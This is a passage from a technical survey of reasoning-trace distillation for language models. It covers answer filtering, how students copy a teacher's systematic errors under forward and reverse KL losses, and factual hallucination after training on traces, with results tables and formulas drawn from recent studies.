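| Remove long paragraphs | 38.0% | 64.5% | 5.7% | 46.8% |

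No filter beat a random sample. The GPT check lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points, although mathematics was the subject it checked. Removing long paragraphs, which DeepSeek also did for its own students, barely changed the mathematics score but cut the code score by more than half. The standard errors on the averages are about half a point, but they come from repeated tests of one trained student, and training a second student on the same data could shift the scores by more.

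For the other subjects, the best filters were a small text classifier trained to prefer R1's responses to those of GPT-4o-mini (code) and a rule that kept the longest answers (science). These filters had little to do with correctness. Because neither was clearly better than training on everything, Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of the final recipe.

Guha and colleagues also retrained students on their earlier OpenThoughts-114K dataset without its verification step. Removing verification raised the 7B student's average from 41.9% to 45.0% but lowered the 32B student's from 64.5% to 62.1%. They conclude that verification may hurt small students and help large ones.

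The subject scores cast doubt on that reading. The verification step covered mathematics, code and puzzles, but not science. Yet science scores changed the most with verification, falling by 5.0 points at 7B and rising by 3.2 points at 32B. Removing wrong science answers can't explain either change, because none were removed. The number of traces, the balance of subjects or chance differences between training runs may explain much of the result.

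How well filtering works also depends on the accuracy of the checker. When Guha and colleagues had a language model judge the mathematics answers in OpenThoughts-114K, the filtered dataset had 114,000 examples. It had only 83,000 when they instead used a program that compares mathematical expressions. A student model trained on the larger set scored 89.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 82.2% for one trained on the smaller set and graded the same way. The program may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, or the second student may have learned less simply because it had fewer examples.

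The same problem arises with code. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write unit tests for Python answers and kept the answers that passed. With 16,000 examples in each training set, the student trained on filtered answers scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and the student trained on unfiltered answers scored 38.5%. The unfiltered student also scored higher on two other code benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at programming than R1, so some of its tests probably failed good programs. Filtering with tests written by each problem's author might give a different result.

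### A large gap on a small test

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a stronger case against filtering in *Hint Tuning*. Their method teaches a reasoning model to spend fewer tokens on easy problems by training it on shortened versions of its own traces, without a stronger teacher. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on the HMMT student contest when trained on all 1,000 of its traces, but 43.3% and 33.3% when trained on only the 421 with correct answers.

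The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, so its extra traces might have helped whether or not their answers were correct. The tests are also very small. The 6.7-point gap on AIME is a difference of two problems.

Every score in this comparison corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests one response per problem. Elsewhere in the paper, Fan and colleagues report 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT for what appears to be the same recipe and model, averaged over 16 responses per problem. Those averages differ from the recipe's scores in this comparison by nine points on one test and 21 on the other, more than the effect of the filter on either.

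Both students also score lower on AIME than the model did before training (73.3%). Because the comparison is between two drops in score, it gives little reason to think that filtering hurts.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, measured the effect of a filter more precisely. Their teacher, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.1, wrote solutions that followed shared outlines, which are not its raw reasoning. Removing solutions with wrong answers cut the training set for MATH by about a fifth, from 9,562 to 7,482, and the set for AQUA, which consists of multiple-choice mathematics questions, by about a tenth.

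| Test | Student | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| MATH (5,000 questions) | Qwen3 1.7B | 59.7% | 60.4% |
| AQUA (254 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| AQUA (254 questions) | Qwen3 1.7B | 74.8% | 74.3% |

With a strong teacher that is wrong a fifth of the time, removing the traces with wrong answers barely changed the scores. Each score is the mean of ten runs, though all ten used the same random seed. Scores on MATH varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so a large effect would have been easy to see.

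### Why wrong traces do so little harm

The simplest explanation is that most steps in a trace with a wrong answer are sound, which also fits the Sky-T1 results. Chandra and colleagues read a small sample of Gemma's solutions. Six of ten solutions with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

One of the flawed solutions is to a problem that asks how many four-course programmes a student can choose from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if each must include English and at least one mathematics course. The answer is nine: three programmes contain both algebra and geometry, three contain algebra but not geometry, and three contain geometry but not algebra. Gemma's solution reached nine by counting the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times. An answer filter would keep this solution and discard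 a sound one with a slip in the final addition.

Chandra and colleagues tested how much error a student model can tolerate in its training data. They prompted Gemma to write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these into the correct solutions and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result.

| Training solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| All correct | 23% |
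| 25% thoroughly wrong | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly wrong | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly wrong | 12% |
| All thoroughly wrong | 8% |
| All ordinary wrong solutions | 19% |

Before training, the student scored 12% without worked examples. Training on ordinary wrong solutions raised that score, while training on thoroughly wrong ones lowered it. The content of the traces therefore affects this student, and ordinary wrong traces do little harm because much of their content is sound. This is compatible with the Sky-T1 result on random digits, where the student was 16 times larger and could already do the arithmetic.

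Another explanation is that an answer filter removes useful traces along with the bad ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that their traces with wrong answers were still useful for training because they came from harder problems. Filtering also removes long attempts. In the Hint Tuning data, it removed the longest explorations of hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

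Removing long traces can lower a student's scores. When Guha and colleagues removed traces longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000, the student's average on four tests fell from 51.4% to 42.3%, though part of the drop may come from having fewer traces. Students can still improve without hard problems, however. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained two larger students only on problems the students could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, and the students improved on other tests.

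Style may also play a part, because a student learns more easily from text that resembles its own, and a teacher's text resembles it whether the answer is right or wrong. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions to MATH without adding to them. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, the 9B model's best result with any training set. The paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the student than the originals, so the rewriting may have helped in some other way, such as making steps clearer.

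Style explains why training on a model's wrong solutions can work better than training on a person's correct ones. It does not explain the small gap in results between wrong and correct solutions from the same model, because those share a style. At the start of training, the average loss per token was 0.58 on Gemma's wrong solutions, 0.57 on its correct ones, and 0.86 on the human solutions. The thoroughly wrong solutions had a similar starting loss of 0.59 but produced the worst student, so bad content can still harm a student when the style is familiar.

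### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate these explanations, a researcher could take problems for which one teacher has produced both correct and wrong traces. For each problem, the researcher would pair a correct trace with a wrong one of similar length, then train one student on the correct traces and another on the wrong ones for the same number of updates. Because both students would train on the same problems in the same style, any gap in their performance would come from the content of the traces.

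Three variations would measure the other effects:

- To measure the effect of losing hard problems, train a third student on the same number of traces from an ordinary answer filter, which changes the mix of problems.
- To find out how much the sound steps contribute, mark the first error in each wrong trace and vary how much text follows it. A program could do this exactly for synthetic problems such as iGSM.
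- To test style, have one model rewrite traces from several sources and repeat the comparison.

Each condition would need several training runs and tests with hundreds of questions. None of the experiments above does all of this. The MATH comparison in Shape of Thought comes nearest, since most of its pairs share a problem. In it, Gemma students trained on correct solutions scored two to four points higher than those trained on solutions with wrong answers. At least for small students and short solutions, that is probably a better estimate of how much wrong answers hurt than the ties in experiments with unmatched problems.

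### Where filtering helps

Filtering consistently helped in Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*. They used small Qwen2.5 models, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, as teachers for larger ones. Each teacher wrote one response to each problem in a subset of MATH. The scores are averages over five tests, four of them in mathematics.

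| Student | Student before training | Teacher | Teacher's own score | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7% | 1.5B | 30.9% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9% | 7B | 50.5% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9% | 14B | 54.7% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

The teachers are smaller than their students, but all except the 1.5B teacher scored higher than their students did before training. Because of reinforcement learning, the 7B teacher scored almost 15 points more than the 14B student.

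Removing traces with wrong answers helped all three students, even though it left them fewer traces to train on. The benefit fell from 5.2 points with the 1.5B teacher to 3.2 and then 1.1 with the two larger teachers. Better teachers write fewer wrong traces, so a filter has less to remove. The 1.5B teacher solves 59% of a standard MATH sample, and the 14B teacher solves about 81%.

Yuan and colleagues drew only one response per test question, and one of the five tests has 40 problems, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The largest gap, on 500 MATH problems, is more reliable. Filtering raised the 7B student's score from 71.2% to 79.0%, a gain of 39 problems.

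These results may also differ from those of Yu, Liang and colleagues because each training problem had only one response. The teacher's mistakes partly cancel out across 16 solutions to a problem, but a student given a single wrong solution sees the same answer in all five passes over the data and never sees a different one for that problem. Training on the wrong traces alone still improved every student by 13 to 17 points.

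The biggest benefit from filtering comes with records of long agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a job. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, on its own records of such tasks. With 1,181 unfiltered records, the model averaged 0.205 over five tests, well below its level before training. With the same number of filtered records, it averaged 0.421, somewhat above that level. About half of the difference comes from one test, on which the unfiltered version scored 0.090 and the filtered version 0.618.

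The two training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the gap. But the filter selected for the quality of the whole record, which is a stricter test than matching a known answer. GLM-4.6 was also trained on its own records. A weaker student can learn new methods from a flawed trace, but GLM-4.6 could already use the good methods in its own records, so training on the bad ones could mostly do harm. In agent tasks, an early mistake also changes the conditions for every later action, so less of a failed record may be worth copying.

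These cases and Countdown suggest that an answer filter should help most when the teacher is often wrong, when the student can't yet do the task, or when a single error removes most of a trace's value. If the teacher is strong and the student already knows the subject, the money spent on filtering would probably be better spent on more traces.

### Wrong traces as negative examples

SFT raises the probability of wrong and correct traces alike. A developer who knows which traces are wrong can instead train the student to avoid them. The simplest loss for a question x with a correct response y⁺ and a wrong response y⁻ is

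$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{|y^-|}\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of the wrong response. The weight α sets how strongly it does so, and α = 0 gives ordinary SFT.

The second term can fall without limit as the probability of the wrong response approaches zero, so a large α can make training unstable. It also penalises every token of the wrong response, including the sound ones. In the earlier response "First 8 then 13", for example, it would penalise the correct step from 8 to 13 along with the error. Most steps in a typical wrong trace are sound, so the penalty falls largely on good reasoning, except where the correct response contains the same steps and the two terms offset each other.

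*Harnessing Negative Signals* presents REDI (Reinforcement Distillation), which trains the student with SFT on correct traces and then, in a second stage, on both correct and wrong ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an established alternative, also trains on pairs of better and worse responses, but it limits how far the student can drift by comparing it with a frozen copy of itself. REDI uses no frozen copy. In the paper's experiments, REDI outperformed both DPO and SimPO, another preference method.

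A 1.5B student trained this way on 131,000 traces from Open-R1, a public reproduction of R1's training data, scored 83.1% on 500 MATH problems. *Harnessing Negative Signals* reports that this matches DeepSeek's own 1.5B student, which trained on about 800,000 examples. The match shows that the whole recipe is efficient, but not how much the wrong traces contributed, because the questions and correct traces also differed.

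REDI recovers some value from traces that a filter would discard, but the developer still has to check which answers are wrong. A checker's mistake also does more damage, because REDI trains the student against a good trace that is marked wrong, while a filter would only discard it.

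## When a teacher's particular errors are copied

Wrong answers do little harm on average when they vary from sample to sample. But when the teacher makes a systematic error, the student trains on many examples of the same mistake and can learn it while its average test score hardly changes.

### Scattered and systematic errors

The SFT loss rewards exact imitation. Take one point in a response where the teacher writes token v with probability q(v) and the student gives it probability p(v). Averaged over many samples of the teacher's text, the loss at that point is

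$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

H(q), the teacher's entropy, measures how much the teacher's choice varies, and training the student cannot change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. A student that fully minimized the loss would therefore make each of the teacher's mistakes exactly as often as the teacher does.

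How much this matters depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem in 40% of its samples. The other 60% might be spread across six wrong answers or all give the same wrong answer. The table shows what a perfect imitator would do in each case, assuming the answer is a single token.

| | Errors scattered over six answers | All errors on one answer |
|---|---|---|
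| Probability of the right answer | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of each wrong answer | 10% | 60% |
| Student's accuracy at temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Student's accuracy at temperature 0.6 | 63% | 34% |
| Student's most common answer | Right | Wrong |

Lowering the temperature to T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which favours the answer that was already most likely. Greedy decoding always gives the most common answer, so the same teacher accuracy can produce a student that is always right on this problem or always wrong, depending on whether that answer is correct.

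In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) distinguish the two cases by sampling several responses to a problem and computing the error rate and the error consistency, which is the share of wrong responses that give the most frequent wrong answer. Both columns of the table have an error rate of 60%, but the consistency is 17% in the left column and 100% in the right. They call a problem "stubborn" if its error rate is at least 60% and its consistency is at least 80%.

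Zhu and colleagues use these figures to diagnose students, but a developer could compute them for a teacher before distillation. The count would miss a faulty step that the teacher repeats if the step leads to different final answers.

A filter that checks traces against a known answer removes the wrong ones whether or not the error is systematic. When the error is systematic, a filter that keeps the majority answer discards the correct 40% and keeps the mistake. Random sub-sampling leaves the proportions unchanged, and drawing more samples from the same teacher only repeats the error.

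### When averaging removes errors

A student can do better than the sources it imitates if their errors cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out conditions for this. In their setting there are k experts, and for each input x, one expert chosen at random supplies the output y. A learner with unlimited data that minimises the usual loss ends up with the average of the experts:

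$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The average score of this mixture is the average of the experts' scores, so a learner that samples at temperature 1 can never beat the best expert. At a low enough temperature, the learner can beat the best expert if its most probable outputs score higher than that expert. Low-temperature sampling then works as a majority vote among the experts.

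Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote succeeds in two situations:

- A single expert gives the right output, except that with some fixed probability it picks an output uniformly at random. A teacher sampled many times is like this if its mistakes scatter evenly.
- Several experts each know a different part of the subject and answer at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of those parts.

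In both situations the errors are spread evenly over all possible outputs, so no wrong output can become more likely than the right one. The proofs do not cover an expert that tends to make the same mistake repeatedly.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on chess games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform those players. The researchers attribute this to stronger players' moves varying less in a given position. A low temperature helped mostly in a few positions, where it kept the model from making a serious blunder.

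Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect with invented facts. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had an independently chosen falsehood for each of the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly with greedy decoding, but only about 20% at temperature 1. They point out that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions, in which case a majority vote does not help. A model can still do well if its sources write mostly about what they know.

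These results apply only loosely to reasoning traces. A chess move or a fact is a short output, while a trace consists of thousands of choices. Many different traces can also lead to the same answer, so choosing the most probable token at each step does not necessarily produce the most common final answer. Voting over the final answers of many responses is closer to what the theory describes. Mixing traces from several teachers might also help, but only if the teachers make different errors, which is doubtful for models that learned from similar data.

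### An error planted in the teacher

Testing whether students copy a particular error requires knowing how often the teacher and the student each make it before training. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in teachers so that they would know these rates. In their main task, a model receives eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and returns an ID and a score for each as a list in JSON, a standard text format for data.

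The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on lists, one in five of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended the list one item early in 19% to 22% of their samples. The students had learned the task from complete lists and made this error in at most one sample in 808.

Plain SFT on the teachers' samples raised the students' error rate by 19 to 23 percentage points across six pairs of models, close to what perfect imitation predicts. Those students started from their original weights, before they had learned the task. In a separate test, Li, Jiang and colleagues started with a Qwen3 student that already wrote complete lists. Its error rate rose by 10.1 points after 42 training steps, or by 18.7 points with a learning rate ten times as high, so starting with the right format gave little protection.

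### Forward and reverse KL

The same study examined whether on-policy distillation passes on fewer errors. In this method, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it, so there is no fixed set of traces to filter, and the errors the student copies depend heavily on the loss.

SFT minimises KL(q‖p), known as forward KL, on the teacher's text. On-policy distillation can use forward KL on the student's text, or it can use reverse KL, which swaps the two models:

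$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by how often the teacher would choose it, and reverse KL by how often the student would. Both reach zero only when the student matches the teacher, including its errors, but one can take much longer than the other to reach zero.

Li, Jiang and colleagues ran both versions for 42 steps of 128 prompts each. The last three columns of the table show the rise in the student's error rate in percentage points.

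| Student | Teacher's error rate | SFT on teacher samples | On-policy, forward KL | On-policy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

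Having the student write the text made little difference by itself. Forward KL still raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points.

The reason lies in the size of the updates. At the point where the list can close early, let q be the teacher's probability of closing it and p the student's. One training step raises the student's log-odds of closing, log(p/(1−p)), in proportion to

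$$\text{forward KL: } q - p \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: } p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

If q is 0.2 and p is 0.0007, these come to 0.199 and 0.004, so forward KL pushes the student towards the error about fifty times as hard. Because of the factor p, reverse KL hardly changes the probability of a choice that the student almost never makes, however often the teacher makes it.

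Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the reverse-KL update, only at that point, to the size it has under forward KL. The Qwen3 student then closed the list early on about 20% of its samples and the Llama student on about 24%. Merely tripling the reverse-KL update at that point raised the Qwen3 student's error rate by 7.2 points, so the protection is fragile.

Other planted errors gave similar results. The student copied a repeated ID in the middle of the list and a wrong row limit in a database query when trained with forward KL, but copied neither when trained with reverse KL. With a teacher that closed the list early on 78% of its samples, forward KL raised the student's rate of early closing to 63%, while reverse KL left it at zero.

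The factor p also slows the learning of anything else the student rarely writes, including true facts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used random tables of digits as "facts", so a model had to memorise an entry to reproduce it reliably. Some teachers had memorised extra tables, while others could combine familiar tables in a new kind of calculation.

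With reverse KL, students scored 79% on the new kind of calculation but only 13% on questions about the new tables. Switching to forward KL restored much of the factual learning. A developer who uses reverse KL to keep out a teacher's odd mistakes will probably keep out some of the teacher's knowledge too.

### A delay, with exceptions

The protection can also wear off with longer training. When Li, Jiang and colleagues extended training to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs with reverse KL acquired the early-closing error and ended with error rates of 17% to 20%, close to the teacher's. The other five stayed at or below one error in 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs acquired the error. The update formula correctly predicts which loss passes on the error quickly, but it does not predict these late cases, and the researchers do not claim to predict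 the speed.

A student that already makes the error gets little protection even at 42 steps. Reverse KL raised the Qwen3 student's error rate by 11.7 points when it started at 0.11%, but by only 1.0 point when it started at 0.05%. Telling those two starting rates apart takes many thousands of samples, so a developer is unlikely to know in advance which kind of student they have. In a second pair of models, the shift from a small increase to a large one came at a starting rate between 0.09% and 0.33%.

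Correcting a common error can also introduce a rare one. Li, Jiang and colleagues built a student that often ran past the end of the list and never closed it early. Training with reverse KL removed the overrun by making the student more likely to close the list, but early closing rose by 9.0 points. When the teacher had no planted error, the overrun disappeared just as completely and early closing did not rise.

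On-policy distillation has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the direction of the KL divergence. The teacher scores each token in the context of what the student has written, and errors in that context can distort the scores. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which a teacher continued 85 wrong student attempts from various points, on problems the teacher usually solves. As the student's part grew longer, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher may therefore score the student's mistake as a good continuation late in a flawed response.

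### What greedy tests miss

After SFT on the faulty teacher's samples, about a fifth of the Qwen3 student's lists at temperature 1 were one item short, but all of its lists from greedy decoding were valid. With forward KL, 99.7% of the greedy outputs were valid. Greedy decoding hid the error because the student was still about four times as likely to finish the list as to stop early. A majority vote removes scattered errors, but it also hides a systematic error as long as that error stays in the minority.

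Users who sample at random will still see the copied error. For a simple choice between two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 cuts a 20% error rate only to about 9%. The student with the 63% error rate failed visibly even with greedy decoding, which produced valid outputs only 16% to 21% of the time.

Greedy tests showed some of the problem in other model families. Forward KL lowered the share of valid greedy outputs to between 89% and 94% for the Olmo and Llama students, compared with a maximum possible 95.3%. Li, Jiang and colleagues recommend also measuring error rates on sampled outputs. Scoring that skips unreadable outputs, or repairs them before grading, can hide these errors too.

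All of these are planted errors in short, structured outputs, not mistakes in long reasoning. Each early close depends on a single token, while a mistake in a reasoning trace, such as a misremembered formula, may span many tokens and be worded differently each time. Even in this study, longer errors transferred only in part. When a teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after a database query, students trained with forward KL learned to keep writing after the query but never wrote that sentence. They saw only their own text during training, and SFT on the teacher's text might have taught them the sentence too.

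Reverse KL may also protect students less against a teacher's natural habits than against planted errors. In a mathematics run with far more training, students adopted phrases from the teacher that they had not used before, however rare those phrases had been at the start.

### Errors that teachers make on their own

There is less evidence on natural errors, because researchers seldom know which mistakes a student would have made without the teacher. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, could measure this directly, though with small physics classifiers, not language models. Their models predict whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. They trained five students with each of six teachers, and also without a teacher.

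In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, a student was more likely to accept the jet if its own teacher had accepted it. Distillation still removed more mistakes than it added in every pair. These students also learned from the true labels, which had 30% of the weight in the loss, whereas students trained on unfiltered traces have no such correction.

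The closest evidence for reasoning in language comes from models that answer questions about images. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 2B student on-policy with an 8B teacher from the same Qwen3-VL family, using an approximation to forward KL. They then collected questions on which the teacher had made a false claim about the image, such as misreading a number in a chart. The student repeated the teacher's false claim in 7.2% of its responses.

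In a second version, the student also trained on 2,530 pairs, each with a false step by the teacher and a corrected one, learning to prefer the correction. The echo rate fell to 3.6%, even though the corrections mostly concerned geometry and the test questions mostly concerned numbers. The share of responses with a correct answer rose only from 50.9% to 52.7%, because other mistakes replaced some of the echoes.

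The 7.2% figure is rough. The researchers counted echoes by matching words, which misses false claims that the student rephrases. Some of the matches may be mistakes that a small model of the same family would make anyway. The drop to 3.6% is better evidence that the training signal matters, but the corrections came from much stronger GPT-6 models, so the student may simply have learned to read images better.

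Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, used Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, to teach an 8B student to predict reaction products. The teacher made a systematic error that arose naturally from the dataset, which often leaves out the chemical that drives a reaction. When that chemical is missing, Kimi K3 typically concludes that no reaction occurs. Filtering out wrong answers would discard those traces and leave the student with few examples of whole classes of reaction.

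Aneesh and colleagues instead showed the teacher the recorded product while it wrote each trace, which let it explain the reaction. The final student scored 42.8% overall, well below the teacher's unaided 57.4%, but it beat the teacher by wide margins on the three classes where the driving chemical was usually missing. Part of that lead may come from later training on the student's own correct answers. This method needs the same answer key as a filter, but it produces traces for the problems that a filter would leave without any.

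## Factual errors and false confidence after training on traces

A hallucination is a false statement of fact that a model presents as true. Training on reasoning traces can make a student hallucinate more in three ways:

- The student can copy a false claim from a trace, as it copies a teacher's other systematic errors.
- The student can learn to state facts as firmly as the teacher does without knowing them.
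- The student's confidence can stop tracking its accuracy, so that its wrong answers look as certain as its right ones.

Removing false claims from the traces keeps the smaller model from copying them, but the other two problems can arise even when every statement in the traces is true.

### False claims in traces with correct answers

An answer filter misses any false claim that doesn't change the final answer. Such claims are common on factual questions because a reasoning model often tries several guesses before settling on one. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models retain these guesses. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on factual questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a whole response if its final answer was right. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the models' reasoning,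 and it flagged 27% to 55% of the sentences as containing a false claim.

The researchers took false claims from rewarded responses and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. After training on a response, the models picked its false claim 4.8 percentage points more often than before. For false claims about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.2 points. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the increase was the same to within 0.2 points whether or not the model retracted the claim later in the same trace.

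These models learned from their own text, not a teacher's. SFT should have a similar effect, because it also trains the student on retracted claims, but Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test this. A model that picks a false claim from a list also won't necessarily state it in an open-ended answer.

### Facts that only the teacher knows

Suppose a question asks where the discoverer of brennite, an invented mineral, was born. The teacher writes, "Brennite was first described by Ilse Varnow, who was born in Tartu." In this example, the statement is true and the teacher learned it in training, but the name never appeared in the student's training data. Before training on the trace, the student gives 60% of its probability where the name appears to expressions of doubt, such as "someone I can't recall", and 40% to various names.

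Training can lower the loss here in two ways. The student can memorise "Varnow", which helps only with this trace. Or it can move the 60% probability it gives to expressing doubt onto names, which makes every name 2.5 times as likely and lowers the loss by log 2.5, or 0.92, on this trace and every similar one. A student that learns to do this will answer a question about another mineral by guessing a plausible name.

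*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied this risk before reasoning distillation became common. The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions with true answers. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, with ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size.

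The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes over the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

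In this formula, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known reliably. When trained only on unknown facts, it correctly answered 95.6% of questions about these reliably known facts at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

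Every answer in this experiment was true, so a filter that removes wrong answers would have kept them all. Removing facts the student didn't know helped, but only when training was long. Most distillation runs make a few passes over the data, which should limit the harm. Making 16 passes over a small set of traces, which raised mathematics scores for Kopiczko and colleagues, could be riskier for factual accuracy.

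Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on new facts causes factual errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a fine-tuned model learns to answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it saw for unfamiliar training questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the loss of known facts to interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts with similar representations. Keeping the model's output close to its earlier output during training cut this loss from about 15 points to 2. Both mechanisms could operate at once, since guessing about unfamiliar facts and forgetting familiar ones are different failures.

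### Better answers with worse reasoning

Medical questions directly test how training on another model's reasoning changes a student's factual claims. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote to medical exam questions. The teacher ran with its thinking mode off, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers, so these were not raw reasoning traces. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged each step of the student's reasoning separately, with instructions to ignore tone.

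After training, the student's accuracy by majority vote over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but the share of its reasoning steps that contained a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. In one case, the student chose the right option before and after training, but the trained version confused a kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Two clinical experts reviewed 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and each found that the share with errors rose by about 13 points.

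| Student | Steps with an error, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 49.1% |

All five students answered more questions correctly after training. Mistral-7B, the exception on step errors, started with much lower accuracy than the others and probably had more basic medicine to learn from the solutions.

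Copying can't explain most of the new errors. Only 17.3% of the teacher's own steps contained an error, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would have become more reliable. The pattern fits the brennite example better. A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised the 8B student's error rate only to 41.1%, perhaps because it states fewer facts that the student lacks. The larger Qwen students, which know more to begin with, also worsened less.

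Some of the increase in factual errors came from the training data. For 4.3% of the solutions, the researchers had shown the teacher the correct option and asked it to reason towards it. Leaving these out reduced the average increase from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a sample of 500 questions. Checking final answers would not have caught the rest, because the error rate also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on questions that the student got right both before and after training.

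The effect depends on the subject. The error rate rose only from 6.7% to 11.3% on grade-school mathematics, and it did not rise on school science questions. Checking the answer to a medical exam question leaves most of the supporting claims unchecked, while a wrong step in arithmetic usually changes the final answer.

### Distilled models on factual questions

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two tests of recall. One was TriviaQA without its usual supporting documents. The other was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that its creators selected to be difficult for GPT-4. The researchers classed five of the reasoning models as trained by distillation alone.

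| Distilled model | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% | −9.6 |
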